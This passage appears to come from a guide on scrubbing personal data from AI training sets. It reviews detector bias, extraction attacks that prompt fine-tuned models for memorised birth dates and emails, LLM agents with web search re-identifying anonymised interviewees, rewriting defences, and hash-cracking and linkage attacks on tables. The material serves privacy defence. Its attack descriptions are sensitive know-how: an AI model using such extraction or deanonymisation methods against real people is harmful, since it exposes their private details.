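Many of the names that detectors miss most often are also ordinary English words. An Dizon and An Son had the lowest recall of all the full names, and Cleveland Spikes had the fifth lowest. These misses tend to cluster in one person's records, because a detector that mistakes "An" for an article will likely do so in most of An Dizon's records. Xiao and colleagues checked whether such names explained the racial gap by comparing only first names with a second meaning, such as Faith and June in the White group, Kenya and Ivory in the Black group, and Young in the Asian group. For most tools, the groups stayed in roughly the same order. Double meanings therefore make names harder to find in every group, but the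 gap has another cause, probably the mix of names in the tools' training data.

Recall also fell in longer notes and in notes with a larger number of different names. Two of the worst notes contained long medication histories with names scattered through them, where the neighbouring words did little to help the detector identify the names.

Training on more varied names helped a lot. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned spaCy on clinical notes filled with names from all 16 sets, its recall on other names from those sets rose from 62% to 95%. NeuroNER's race gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points, although spaCy's barely changed. Fine-tuning on popular names alone lowered NeuroNER's recall from 95% to 87% and almost quadrupled its gap between common and rare names. A shop that trains a detector on its most frequent customers' names could likewise make it worse at finding rare ones.

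These tests have limits. The names and racial categories are American, the researchers inferred the race associated with each name from mortgage applications, and companies may have improved their tools since 2023. A name also doesn't prove anyone's race. But *Behind the Mask* (2022) argues that if most people with a certain name belong to one group and software keeps missing that name, the group bears more of the privacy risk.

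### A test on medical and legal conversations

A missed name matters more if a model later reveals it. Furukawa and Oprea measured the leakage from fine-tuned models and the quality of the scrubbing that might prevent it. They started with medical and legal questions and answers from Reddit. They invented people to ask the questions, each with a name, birth date, address and other details, and had a language model extend each exchange with a task that needed those details, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby law firm. Each invented person appeared in two to three conversations on average. Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details in the assistant's replies because this kind of fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce only the replies.

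Their attacker knows someone's name and wants that person's city, email address or date of birth. The attacker gives the fine-tuned model a prompt such as "The date of birth of Joan Pettifer is" and looks for likely completions. Ordinary search methods drop a candidate as soon as its first few characters look improbable, so Furukawa and Oprea's method keeps hundreds of partial answers alive for longer. For cities and birth dates, it also corrects for answers that the model would give about anyone. Write $C$ for a candidate, $P_t$ for the prompt about Joan and $P_g$ for a general prompt such as "The date of birth is". The score is

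$$s(C) = \log \Pr(C \mid P_t) - \log \Pr(C \mid P_g).$$

A common birth date is highly probable with both prompts, so its score stays low. A date ranks higher if it becomes much more probable when Joan's name appears.

The table gives the share of attempts on the medical model in which the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses, before and after fine-tuning. The city figures exclude New York and Los Angeles, which the original model predicted for nearly everyone.

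| What the attacker has | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Name and the redacted conversation | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0% → 2.6% |

Much of the attacker's success with cities and email addresses comes from guesswork that needs no private data, but fine-tuning clearly raises the success rate. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms and five guesses at an email address, fine-tuning made almost no difference in a model with 3 billion parameters, but it raised the success rate by 4.8 points in one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion.

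The second row of the table shows the risk of scrubbing only some copies of the data. If the shop shared a scrubbed copy of its emails with a contractor but trained its model on the originals, the contractor would have the text that helps an attacker most.

Furukawa and Oprea then ran Presidio over both sets of conversations. These are the results for the medical set:

| Type | Precision | Masked with the correct label | Masked with any label |
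|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 78% | 99% |
| Person | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Web address | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Location | 56% | 53% | 62% |
| Date or time | 13% | 100% | 100% |

The scrubber had its lowest recall on locations, leaving 38% of them readable by Furukawa and Oprea's own figures. They write that nearly half stayed unmasked, but that fits only the stricter count, which treats a location masked under the wrong label as a miss. Some of the readable locations were street addresses and zip codes. Cities were also among the details that the attack recovered most often, so the scrubber was weakest on a type of detail the models readily leak.

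Presidio had the opposite problem with dates. It caught all of them, but for every real date it masked, it also masked almost seven other things, including zip codes and quantities of medicine. Replacing doses with a date placeholder is a serious loss in training data for a medical assistant. The results for the legal set are almost identical to two decimal places, even for dates. This is surprising, since legal questions presumably mention fewer doses, and it suggests that much of the over-masking comes from text common to both sets.

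The damage from scrubbing was barely visible in the usual measures. When Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned on scrubbed text, perplexity on held-out medical replies rose only from 2.37 to 2.47, and the replies were about as similar to the reference answers as before. The harm appeared in tasks that needed personal details. The model trained on unscrubbed text never left a stray placeholder in its reply, but the scrubbed models had learned to write one where a name should be, such as in a letter to a doctor. Their replies were free of placeholders in only 64.3% of medical turns and 84.8% of legal turns, even though the user or a supplied document had given them the real details.

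That problem is specific to masking. Realistic surrogates would give the model normal letters to imitate, although they wouldn't restore the doses. The measure is also narrow, because a reply without placeholders can still be wrong. Furukawa and Oprea do not report attacking the scrubbed models, so their study shows how badly Presidio performed on this text but not how much leakage it prevented.

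### Personal data the filter never examined

The scrubber in that study processed all the text, but large datasets often contain personal data in places that no filter checks. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web for training image models. The paper lists the processing steps as collecting and downloading the images, removing sexual and other unsafe content, removing duplicates of test images, and blurring faces. The steps do not include scrubbing captions or text inside images.

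In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million items. They used software to read the text in the images, ran Presidio on that text and the captions, and checked the flagged items by hand because many detections were false. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

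They also counted résumés. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 805 were legible and apparently genuine. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news item that matched the name and at least three other details. Scaled up to the full collection, this gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people whom a stranger could find online. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

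Scale is a problem for the blurring tool, as it is for a text scrubber. Its recall was about 91% when CommonPool's makers tested it. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, over 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces where the blurring tool had detected none. At that rate, the whole collection has at least 100 million such images. Most of the missed faces were tiny, and many would be hard to recognise, but some were clear. Anyone who downloads CommonPool can also switch the blurring off.

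Some of the personal data was in the image files' metadata rather than visible in the pictures. Cameras can store a photograph's place and time there, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this information. In a sample of images with location tags, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also came with a full name.

The audit is weak evidence about text scrubbers, because nobody had run one on CommonPool. But it does show how little we can learn about a whole dataset from a recall figure. If Joan attached a photo of her damaged parcel with the address label showing, a scrubber that found every identifier in the text of her email would have 100% recall but leave her address in the training data.

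### How removing some identifiers affects the others

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that the risk to one identifier depends partly on which others are in the training data. They worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text to which they had added email addresses from the Enron collection, each appearing once. They then prompted each model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted how many of the added addresses appeared in its output.

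In one experiment, Borkar and colleagues built ten training sets and trained a separate model on each. The smallest set contained 10% of the addresses, the next contained those and another 10%, and so on up to all of them. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them, about five times as many for twice the addresses. More worryingly, addresses already in the training data became easier to extract as other people's were added. Extraction of the original 10% rose by a factor of up to about 7.5. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger training set, more of the shared addresses could be extracted from the model trained on the larger set.

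In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues extracted what addresses they could from a model, deleted those addresses from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again on what was left, and repeated the attack with the same prompts. The new model did not reveal the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the earlier model had not. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds, and other prompts might still have worked. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because retraining involves some chance, they trained five more models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

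The first model was already close to revealing the newly exposed addresses, since it gave them a higher probability than the addresses that no model ever revealed. Borkar and colleagues compare memorisation to an onion, because removing one layer of memorised data exposes the next.

The two experiments found that adding addresses to the training data increases leakage and that removing them exposes new ones. These results are compatible because removing addresses reduces the total number a model reveals and makes most of the remaining ones safer, but can still leave a few individuals worse off than before.

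This is a problem for an organisation that plans to train first and remove personal data later. If Joan asks the shop to delete her data and the shop retrains without her emails, another customer's address may start to leak. The shop also can't assume that the remaining data is safe after running an extraction attack and deleting what it recovers.

This is a much weaker objection to scrubbing everything before training. The experiment with growing training sets supports full scrubbing, because models trained on less PII leaked less. A good scrubber would also remove far more than the 10% that Borkar and colleagues deleted at random. But nobody has tested what happens to the last 2% when a scrubber removes the other 98%, and those leftovers are disproportionately the odd names and formats that detectors miss. The experiments also used only email addresses, which Presidio caught every time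 in Furukawa and Oprea's test, so the results may be a poor guide to the names and places that scrubbers leave behind.

Borkar and colleagues also found that an address could become extractable long after the model had trained on it, when later training text contained similar names. They identified 177 such cases. When they removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of the addresses became extractable. Since most organisations start from a model that someone else trained on web data, fine-tuning on customer emails could expose addresses that the organisation never held. Scrubbing the emails can't delete those addresses from the model, but it would remove many of the names that might make them extractable.

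## Identifying people from text that contains no identifiers

A scrubber can fail in two ways. It can miss an identifier, as when a detector overlooks Neil's name. It can also remove every identifier and still leave a description that fits only one person. Better detection reduces the misses but does nothing about the description. Here is Joan's email after a perfect scrub that also masks the date and the town:

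> Hello, this is [NAME], order [NUMBER]. The Hartley blood-pressure monitor I bought on [DATE] never came. Please ring me on [PHONE], or try my brother [NAME] on [PHONE]. My email is [EMAIL]. I'm the only pharmacist in [PLACE] so I can't get away to collect it, and my cardiologist wants readings before my operation.

How many people could have written this? With invented but plausible figures, take a country of 60 million in which one person in 1,000 is a pharmacist. That leaves 60,000 people. If one in 50 of them is the only pharmacist in town, 1,200 remain. If one in 300 of those is waiting for an operation that involves a cardiologist, four remain:

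$$60{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{300} = 4.$$

The multiplication assumes that the three facts are unrelated, which is only roughly true, but even if the result is five times too low, only 20 people fit all three. How far a reader can narrow the candidates depends on what they already know. A stranger can look up pharmacies but not waiting lists, so they could get no further than 1,200 people. A neighbour who has heard about the operation would recognise Joan at once.

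In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure. They took people from US census records who were almost unique on five quasi-identifiers, gave each an invented direct identifier, and had a language model write texts mentioning these details. They ran 12 scrubbing tools over the texts and had GPT-4.1 guess the details from what was left. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or if the recovered quasi-identifiers gave better than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

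When the texts stated the details plainly, scrubbing still left 44% of people re-identifiable on average, mostly through quasi-identifiers. When the texts used odd spellings and formats, the figure rose to 69%, and for detectors such as Presidio the main cause became direct identifiers they had missed. When the texts only implied the quasi-identifiers, scrubbing made little difference, and the attacker re-identified 32% of people before it and 28% after. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an implied detail. Someone wrote online about walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The left shark appeared in the half-time show at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals where the writer lived without naming a place.

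### Attacks with ordinary models and web search

Matching details like these to a named person could take an investigator hours, but language models that search the web can now do it in minutes.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists in 125 of the interviews, using only the transcripts and the public web. One model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and another searched for matching publications. The second model gave its top confidence rating to seven matches, and Li accepted six after comparing methods, timelines and teams by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

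Six links to publications do not necessarily identify six people, because a dissertation has one author but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Three more teams have tried to identify people from the same interviews: Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026), and Wen and Li (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026).

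| Attack | Interviews | Matches accepted | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists with published work | 6 of 7 top-rated | Comparison with the publications by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists | 6 | Several details, plus public evidence |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 of 11 named | Judgement by hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Same person in at least three of four runs |

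Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, since the dataset has no list of participants. A model can also name the same wrong person three times in a row. The success rate depends heavily on which interviews are counted. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews that mentioned published work but only 5% of all the scientists. Wen and Li's rate across all professions was 3.4%. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they describe their projects in detail and then publish them.

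Lermen and colleagues also ran tests on people whose identities they knew. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and had a model strip out names, handles and personal links. Given a summary of each person's posts, a model with web search named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. It declined to name anyone for nearly all the rest.

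In a larger test, the attacker started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The attack found 45.1% of the people when the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, found 0.1%. Everyone in the test had an account among the 89,000, which a real attacker couldn't assume. Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide.

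People are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more. The same applies to emails linked by a consistent pseudonym.

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx because real interviews don't come with the speakers' identities, which are needed to check a model's answers. They took 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities, gathered facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an interview for each person that hinted at those facts. Reviewers then removed direct identifiers. Wen and Li gave the transcripts to 15 set-ups of commercial and open-weight models, four of them without web search, and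 instructed each to identify the speakers. The software blocked search results from the Reddit forum where the people had answered questions. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right.

The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Most of the names that models proposed were wrong, and even for the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18% to 45% were right. But when Wen and Li kept only the names that those models had rated high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right. An attacker can therefore discard most of the false matches without checking them. Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of speakers from what they had learned in training.

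Wen and Li point out that these people all had a public presence on the web, so the rates don't apply to the general population. Results also varied by job. When only high-confidence answers are counted, the average set-up identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors, who share film credits with large casts.

A smaller test by Ko and colleagues comes closer to a shop's emails. They masked the identifiers in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave all the conversations to a model with web search, which identified one person. The researchers could confirm the name because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 possible users. The model used location and affiliation to find a broad set of candidates, narrowed it by research topic, and matched events mentioned in the chats to a public career history. Most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group. One case in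 30 is weak evidence of the true rate, but it suggests that a stranger would fail to identify the writers of most support emails and would succeed with a few unusually specific ones like Joan's.

### How far this applies to a trained model

In all these experiments the attacker reads the text itself. Someone who queries the shop's model sees only its outputs, and could identify Joan this way only if they combined her job, her small town and her operation. A model that has learned only how customers complain about late parcels won't reveal those details. The success rates above therefore measure the risk of sharing a scrubbed dataset, and the risk from a model trained on it should usually be much lower.

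That difference disappears if the attacker gets the dataset. The shop might publish it or send it to a contractor, or a thief might copy it. Scrubbing can make this more likely if staff treat the cleaned copy as anonymous and share it more freely than the original.

A model can also make a person identifiable by repeating its training text. Masking Joan's name doesn't stop a model from memorising the rest of her email, and a single sentence in that email contains all three facts that narrowed 60 million people to four.

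Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested both scrubbed records and text generated by a model. Their attacker knew three facts about a person and looked for the record that best matched those facts. They then used a language model to measure how much of the person's original record the match revealed. After scrubbing with Microsoft's Azure service, 74% of the information in a set of medical notes could still be inferred. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-2 on the private text and generated new records with it, the figure was 48%.

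Neither number is a re-identification rate. The 74% includes symptoms and medical history that a useful medical dataset has to keep, and a generated record can resemble a real patient's simply because many patients have similar complaints. Still, the attacker in the GPT-2 test saw only the model's output, so an organisation shouldn't assume that generated text is anonymous just because no customer wrote it.

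### Blurring the details by rewriting

If the remaining description could still identify someone, a language model can rewrite it. The end of Joan's email might become "I work alone so I can't get away to collect it, and my doctor wants readings soon." This change would remove almost nothing useful to a model that answers questions about deliveries, but a model meant to help cardiac patients would lose the details it needs.

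Staab and colleagues use two models to anonymize text. One predicts the writer's age, location, occupation and other attributes, and the other edits the details those predictions relied on. They repeat this for several rounds, and after three, the first model's accuracy had fallen from 66.3% to 45.3%. In a study with 50 participants, people consistently preferred the rewritten texts to those from a conventional scrubber.

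This method depends on knowing what to hide. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the full list of attributes that their texts could contain, it cut re-identification from 100% to 2% for plainly stated details. With Presidio's general list of identifiers, it left 56% of people re-identifiable, which is worse than the 41% left by Presidio itself. An organisation with varied text doesn't have the full list, because it can't predict details such as a customer being a town's only pharmacist.

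Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, try to solve this with a tool called AURA. A model with web search first works out which details in a text could identify its author. AURA then masks those passages, generates several replacements, and keeps the version that reveals the least about the author, using loss of meaning mainly to break ties. They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group.

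The table shows the range across three attacking models. Each paired fact links something about the speaker's background to something they said. "Meaning kept" is the share of these pairs that another model could still recover.

| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
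| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA protected people best, but it lost about a quarter of the meaning. Asking a model to anonymise the text gave mixed results. The detailed instructions, which also specified what to preserve, kept nearly all the meaning but left about as many people exposed as Presidio did. Li and colleagues also tested a method that randomly replaces words, with a DP guarantee for each word. At a strict setting, it stopped every attack but destroyed all the measured meaning. At the loosest setting, attackers re-identified 4 to 10 people and 59.3% of the meaning survived, so AURA did better on both measures.

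In AgentDoxx, Wen and Li tested simpler edits on 143 transcripts whose speakers at least one attacker had already identified. Averaged over 12 set-ups, masking with Presidio lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of transcripts. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered accuracy to 45.9%, and replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%. Even with false details, several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Training a model on false details would also teach it things that aren't true.

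Telling the attacking model to respect privacy produced the largest drop, to 21.6%. A data owner can't rely on this, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model writes the instructions. In 37% of the cases where the models named nobody, the right name had already appeared in their search results.

For training data in particular, the best evidence comes from Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, who worked at Google DeepMind. They had Gemini rewrite sentences containing 108 kinds of identifier, and it removed 99% of them, compared with 53% for a commercial detector. They then trained models on descriptions of invented companies in which the current chief executive was public and the incoming one was private:

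| Training text | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Scrubbed by the commercial detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by Gemini | 25% | 0% |

Rewriting removed personal information with far less damage than the scrubber did, because the detector deleted every name, whether or not it was private. But Jiang and colleagues leave for future work the private facts that a reader could infer from the rest of a document or from several documents together. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a model would detect Joan's remark about being the only pharmacist.

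Rewriting also takes computation, which Jiang and colleagues estimate could be up to about a third of that needed for a full training run on the same data. Using smaller, fine-tuned models would reduce this, and the organisation can reuse the cleaned text. The rewriting model also has to read the raw emails, but the shop could avoid sending them to another company by running an open-weight model itself. AURA worked about as well with two open-weight Qwen models as with GPT-4.1.

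Like scrubbing, rewriting comes with no mathematical guarantee, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about AURA. A test shows only that particular attackers failed at the time, and later attackers will have better models and more web pages to search. In Li's study of the scientists, only one top-rated match failed the check. It involved a project that was apparently still under review, and Li expects that interview to become easier to identify once the paper is published.

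## Removing identifiers from tables

The shop also wants to train on its customer table, which needs different tools from an email. A text scrubber has to determine what each word refers to, but every value in a table's "Phone" column should be a phone number, so one decision covers the whole column. The exception is a column of free text, such as staff notes, where each cell needs a text scrubber.

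The regular layout also helps attackers. An attacker has to read Joan's email to identify her from it, but can match the shop's table to a second table containing names and birth dates with one database command.

Here are five invented customers, with phone numbers and staff notes added to the columns shown earlier and the customer number left out:

| Name | Phone | Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Occupation | Last purchase | Notes |
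|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pettifer | 07700 900142 | 14 Feb 1971 | F | QX4 7LD | Pharmacist | Blood-pressure monitor | If out, ring Neil on 07700 900388 |
| Maureen Tasker | 07700 900517 | 2 Sep 1976 | F | QX4 2PB | Dentist | Blood-pressure monitor | |
| Imran Sethi | 07700 900263 | 30 Jun 1988 | M | QX9 1TR | Electrician | Kettle | Leave by the shed |
| Colin Marsh | 07700 900845 | 11 Jan 1983 | M | QX9 6HE | Bus driver | Hearing-aid batteries | |
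| Agnes Bell | 07700 900071 | 5 May 1958 | F | QX7 3JW | Taxi driver | Walking frame | |

### Working out what each column holds

A person can label the columns of a five-row table by hand, but a company with thousands of tables needs software. The simplest kind reads only the headers. In Microsoft's tool for SQL databases, an administrator writes keywords with wildcards, and the software compares them with each column's metadata. A search for "%phone%" would find "home_phone" but miss a column of phone numbers called "contact_2". Searching headers can also produce false matches, since a column called "Name" might list products.

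Other tools look at the values. Google Cloud predicts a column's type if one type clearly predominates, and lists any others with a rough share of the rows. In its example, a column of drug codes also seems to contain people's names in about 2% of rows. The service also estimates how likely the column is to contain free text and how many of its values are unique, since a column of mostly unique values may hold identifiers.

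Presidio has a separate module for tables. Microsoft's *Presidio structured* explains that the module runs the text recognisers on the cells and gives each column a single label, by default the type detected most often. It then transforms every value in the labelled columns. The code in Microsoft's *Presidio Structured API Reference* ignores cells with no detections when it chooses the label, so a single detection is enough to label a column. If the only detection in a column of a million product names is one "Hartley" mistaken for a surname, Presidio labels the column "person" and replaces all million values.

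Sampling causes the opposite error. Presidio checks every row unless the user asks for a sample. Suppose 2% of the shop's notes contain a name, and the user samples 50 rows to save time. Even with a perfect recogniser, the chance of seeing no names is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

and the notes would then pass through untouched. So Presidio would either replace the whole notes column or leave Neil's number in it. Microsoft lists better support for columns with free text as future work, and Microsoft's *Getting started with structured and semi-structured de-identification with Presidio* still describes the package as an alpha version. The module can also miss an obvious column. In an example from Microsoft's *Presidio Structured Basic Usage Notebook*, it replaces names, cities and states but leaves "123 Main St" and the other street addresses as they were.

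Google Cloud treats a high free-text score as a warning that a column may be a comment field, where someone might have typed "Customer was born on January 1, 1985". It recommends running a full inspection to find the identifiers, then masking or tokenising them. The shop could do the same by sending its notes through the scrubber it uses for emails.

Some columns identify people only when combined with other data. Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025), in *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, give the example of a device number in an inventory of office computers, which points to a person if another table records which employee has which device. They gave GPT-4o the dataset's title and description, all the column names and the ten most frequent values in the column being checked. On public datasets from Kaggle and OpenML, this worked much better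 than Presidio or CASSED, a smaller model that examines one column at a time. CASSED did best on the mostly synthetic collection that had supplied its training data, so its score there is probably a poor guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar tables. Presidio's text module beat its table module on every dataset they tried.

*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) uses a language model in two steps. The model first labels a column from its name and five values. It then uses the whole table to classify the column as sensitive or not, since addresses, for example, might belong to companies rather than people. On 66 real tables with 2,061 columns, this approach reached 94% recall, compared with 63% for commercial tools, and the second step removed many false alarms. Five values are usually enough to recognise a phone column, but if only 2% of the entries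 in a notes column contain names, a sample of five will miss them about 90% of the time.

### Dropping, hashing and tokenising

Once the shop knows that a column contains direct identifiers, the safest choice is to drop it. A model that predicts purchases has no use for names. Phone numbers are harder to give up if the shop uses them to match customers with a second table, such as deliveries. It could then replace each number with a code (these are invented):

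| Phone | Hash | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 07700 900142 | 9c41e7… | T-58103 |
| 07700 900517 | 2fb80a… | T-11946 |
| 07700 900263 | e05d3c… | T-73320 |
| 07700 900845 | 71aa96… | T-40877 |
| 07700 900071 | c8f214… | T-29651 |

A hash function always gives the same code for the same number, so an attacker can hash every possible number, just as with scrubbed text. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, so there are at most a billion of them. At a million hashes a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage, hashing them all takes

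$$\frac{10^9}{10^6} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 17 minutes. The attacker then looks up 9c41e7… in the results and reads off Joan's number. The same list works for every row. Birth dates are even easier, because 110 years contain only about 40,000 days.

Adding a different random value to each number before hashing, and storing that value in the row, forces the attacker to start again for every customer, but each customer still takes only 17 minutes. Hashing with a secret key works much better, because the attacker can't compute the codes without it. The protection then depends on keeping the key away from anyone who gets the table.

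A token is either a random code, which the shop records in a separate lookup table, or an encrypted version of the number. Google Cloud's *Take charge of your data* shows a phone number replaced by another ten-digit string, which the service can turn back into the original. An attacker can't compute the original number from a random token, but anyone who gets the lookup table has all the numbers.

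Hashes and tokens both keep a customer's records linked, which lets the shop join purchases to deliveries. However, an outsider who obtains both tables can join them too. The shop should drop the phone column if the training data has only one row per customer and doesn't need to be joined to other data.

### Why the remaining columns still identify people

Removing names and phone numbers from a table leaves birth date, sex and zip code, which together single out an estimated 63% to 87% of Americans. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) cites the higher figure, which is based on five-digit zip codes.

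A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so high. With two sexes, 365 birthdays and 80 years of birth, there are 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 people live in a zip code and are spread evenly over those combinations, the chance that nobody else shares yours is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{9{,}999} \approx 0.84.$$

With 30,000 residents it falls to 0.60. Joan is easier to single out than people in either group, because a full British postcode typically covers only a street or part of one. Coarser details can also single people out if the area is small enough. In the 2010 US census, 44% of people had a unique combination of census block, age and sex, according to *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022).

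Data other than demographics, such as film ratings, can also serve as quasi-identifiers. Netflix released film ratings without names for a competition, and researchers showed in 2008 that a few ratings and approximate dates could pick out a subscriber. Ko and colleagues repeated the attack with language-model agents. They sampled 1,000 users from the Netflix data, gave the agent a few of one user's ratings, and asked it to find the matching user. They

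had shifted about half the scores by a star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agent could run code but not search the web.

| Ratings known | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 98.3–98.8% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 90.5–91.8% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 53.3% | 56.0–60.2% |

The ranges for the classical method come from two settings for how far apart the dates may be. With two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the classical method, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse and varied a lot between samples. With eight ratings, the agents had little advantage because the classical method was already nearly perfect. The agents had only general instructions in plain language, whereas the classical method needed someone to design a scoring formula for this kind of data. The target was always among the 1,000 users, which makes the task easier than searching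 the full release of about 480,000.

### Generalising and suppressing to reach k-anonymity

Generalising means replacing a value with a broader one, such as a birth date with a decade. Suppressing means removing a value or a whole row. A table is k-anonymous if each row's combination of values for the chosen quasi-identifiers occurs in at least k rows. Cohen notes that 5 is a common choice for k, but 2 is enough to show how k-anonymity works.

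The shop drops names, phone numbers and notes, and suppresses occupation because all five differ. It keeps the decade of birth and the first part of the postcode. Joan and Maureen now match, as do Imran and Colin. Agnes matches nobody, so the shop removes her row:

| Born | Sex | Postcode | Last purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | F | QX4 | Blood-pressure monitor |
| 1970s | F | QX4 | Blood-pressure monitor |
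| 1980s | M | QX9 | Kettle |
| 1980s | M | QX9 | Hearing-aid batteries |

The table is 2-anonymous. An attacker who knows Joan's birth date, sex and postcode has at most a one-in-two chance of guessing which of the first two rows is hers. In a k-anonymous table, the chance is at most 1/k.

Dropping Agnes removes a fifth of the customers. The shop could keep her by putting all three women in a group labelled "1950–79, F, QX" and leaving the men's rows as they are. Specialists call this local recoding, because the level of detail varies between groups. Global recoding uses the same level for every row, so keeping Agnes would also make the men's rows less detailed. Larger tables usually lose a smaller share of their rows, because more people resemble each other. In one example from Google Cloud, every row belonged to a group of fewer than ten people until the analysts converted ages to ranges.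 They then had to drop only 3.9% of rows to reach k = 10.

Counting rows can overstate k if customers appear more than once. Google Cloud gives an example with eight rows about four people. Three rows have one zip code and five have another, so the table looks 3-anonymous. But one person has a single row and another has three, and neither shares their set of zip codes with anyone else, so both are unique. A shop that stores one row per purchase should group the rows by customer before it calculates k.

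The shop also has to decide which columns an attacker might know. It treated the last purchase as something to protect, but a neighbour who saw a delivery might use that purchase to find the customer's row.

### How groups and repeated releases give people away

Joan and Maureen both bought a blood-pressure monitor. An attacker who knows that Joan is a customer, and knows her age and postcode, can't tell which of the two rows is hers but can still learn what she bought.

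A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires at least l different sensitive values in every group. This rules out the first group, but as Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez explain, an attacker can still learn about the people in a diverse group. Suppose 1% of the people in a medical table have a disease. A group in which half have it is as diverse as a yes-or-no column can be, but it raises an attacker's estimate for each member from 1% to 50%. Another rule, t-closeness, limits how far the distribution of sensitive values in each group can differ from the distribution in the whole table. The stricter the limit, the less the table can show about how purchases vary with age or place, which may be what the model is supposed to learn.

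The next failure needs a second release. Suppose the shop gives another team a table that groups the same five customers by line of work. Imran is the only one in a building trade, so the shop removes his row:

| Line of work | Last purchase |
|---|---|
| Health | Blood-pressure monitor |
| Health | Blood-pressure monitor |
| Transport | Hearing-aid batteries |
| Transport | Walking frame |

This table is also 2-anonymous. Suppose an attacker knows that Colin, a bus driver born in 1983 who lives in QX9, is a customer. The first table shows that he bought a kettle or hearing-aid batteries. The second shows that he bought hearing-aid batteries or a walking frame. He must have bought the batteries, because only they are in both. His group had two different purchases in each table, so l-diversity wouldn't have protected him. The attacker can also work out that the other man in the first table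 bought the kettle.

### Cohen's attacks and the replies

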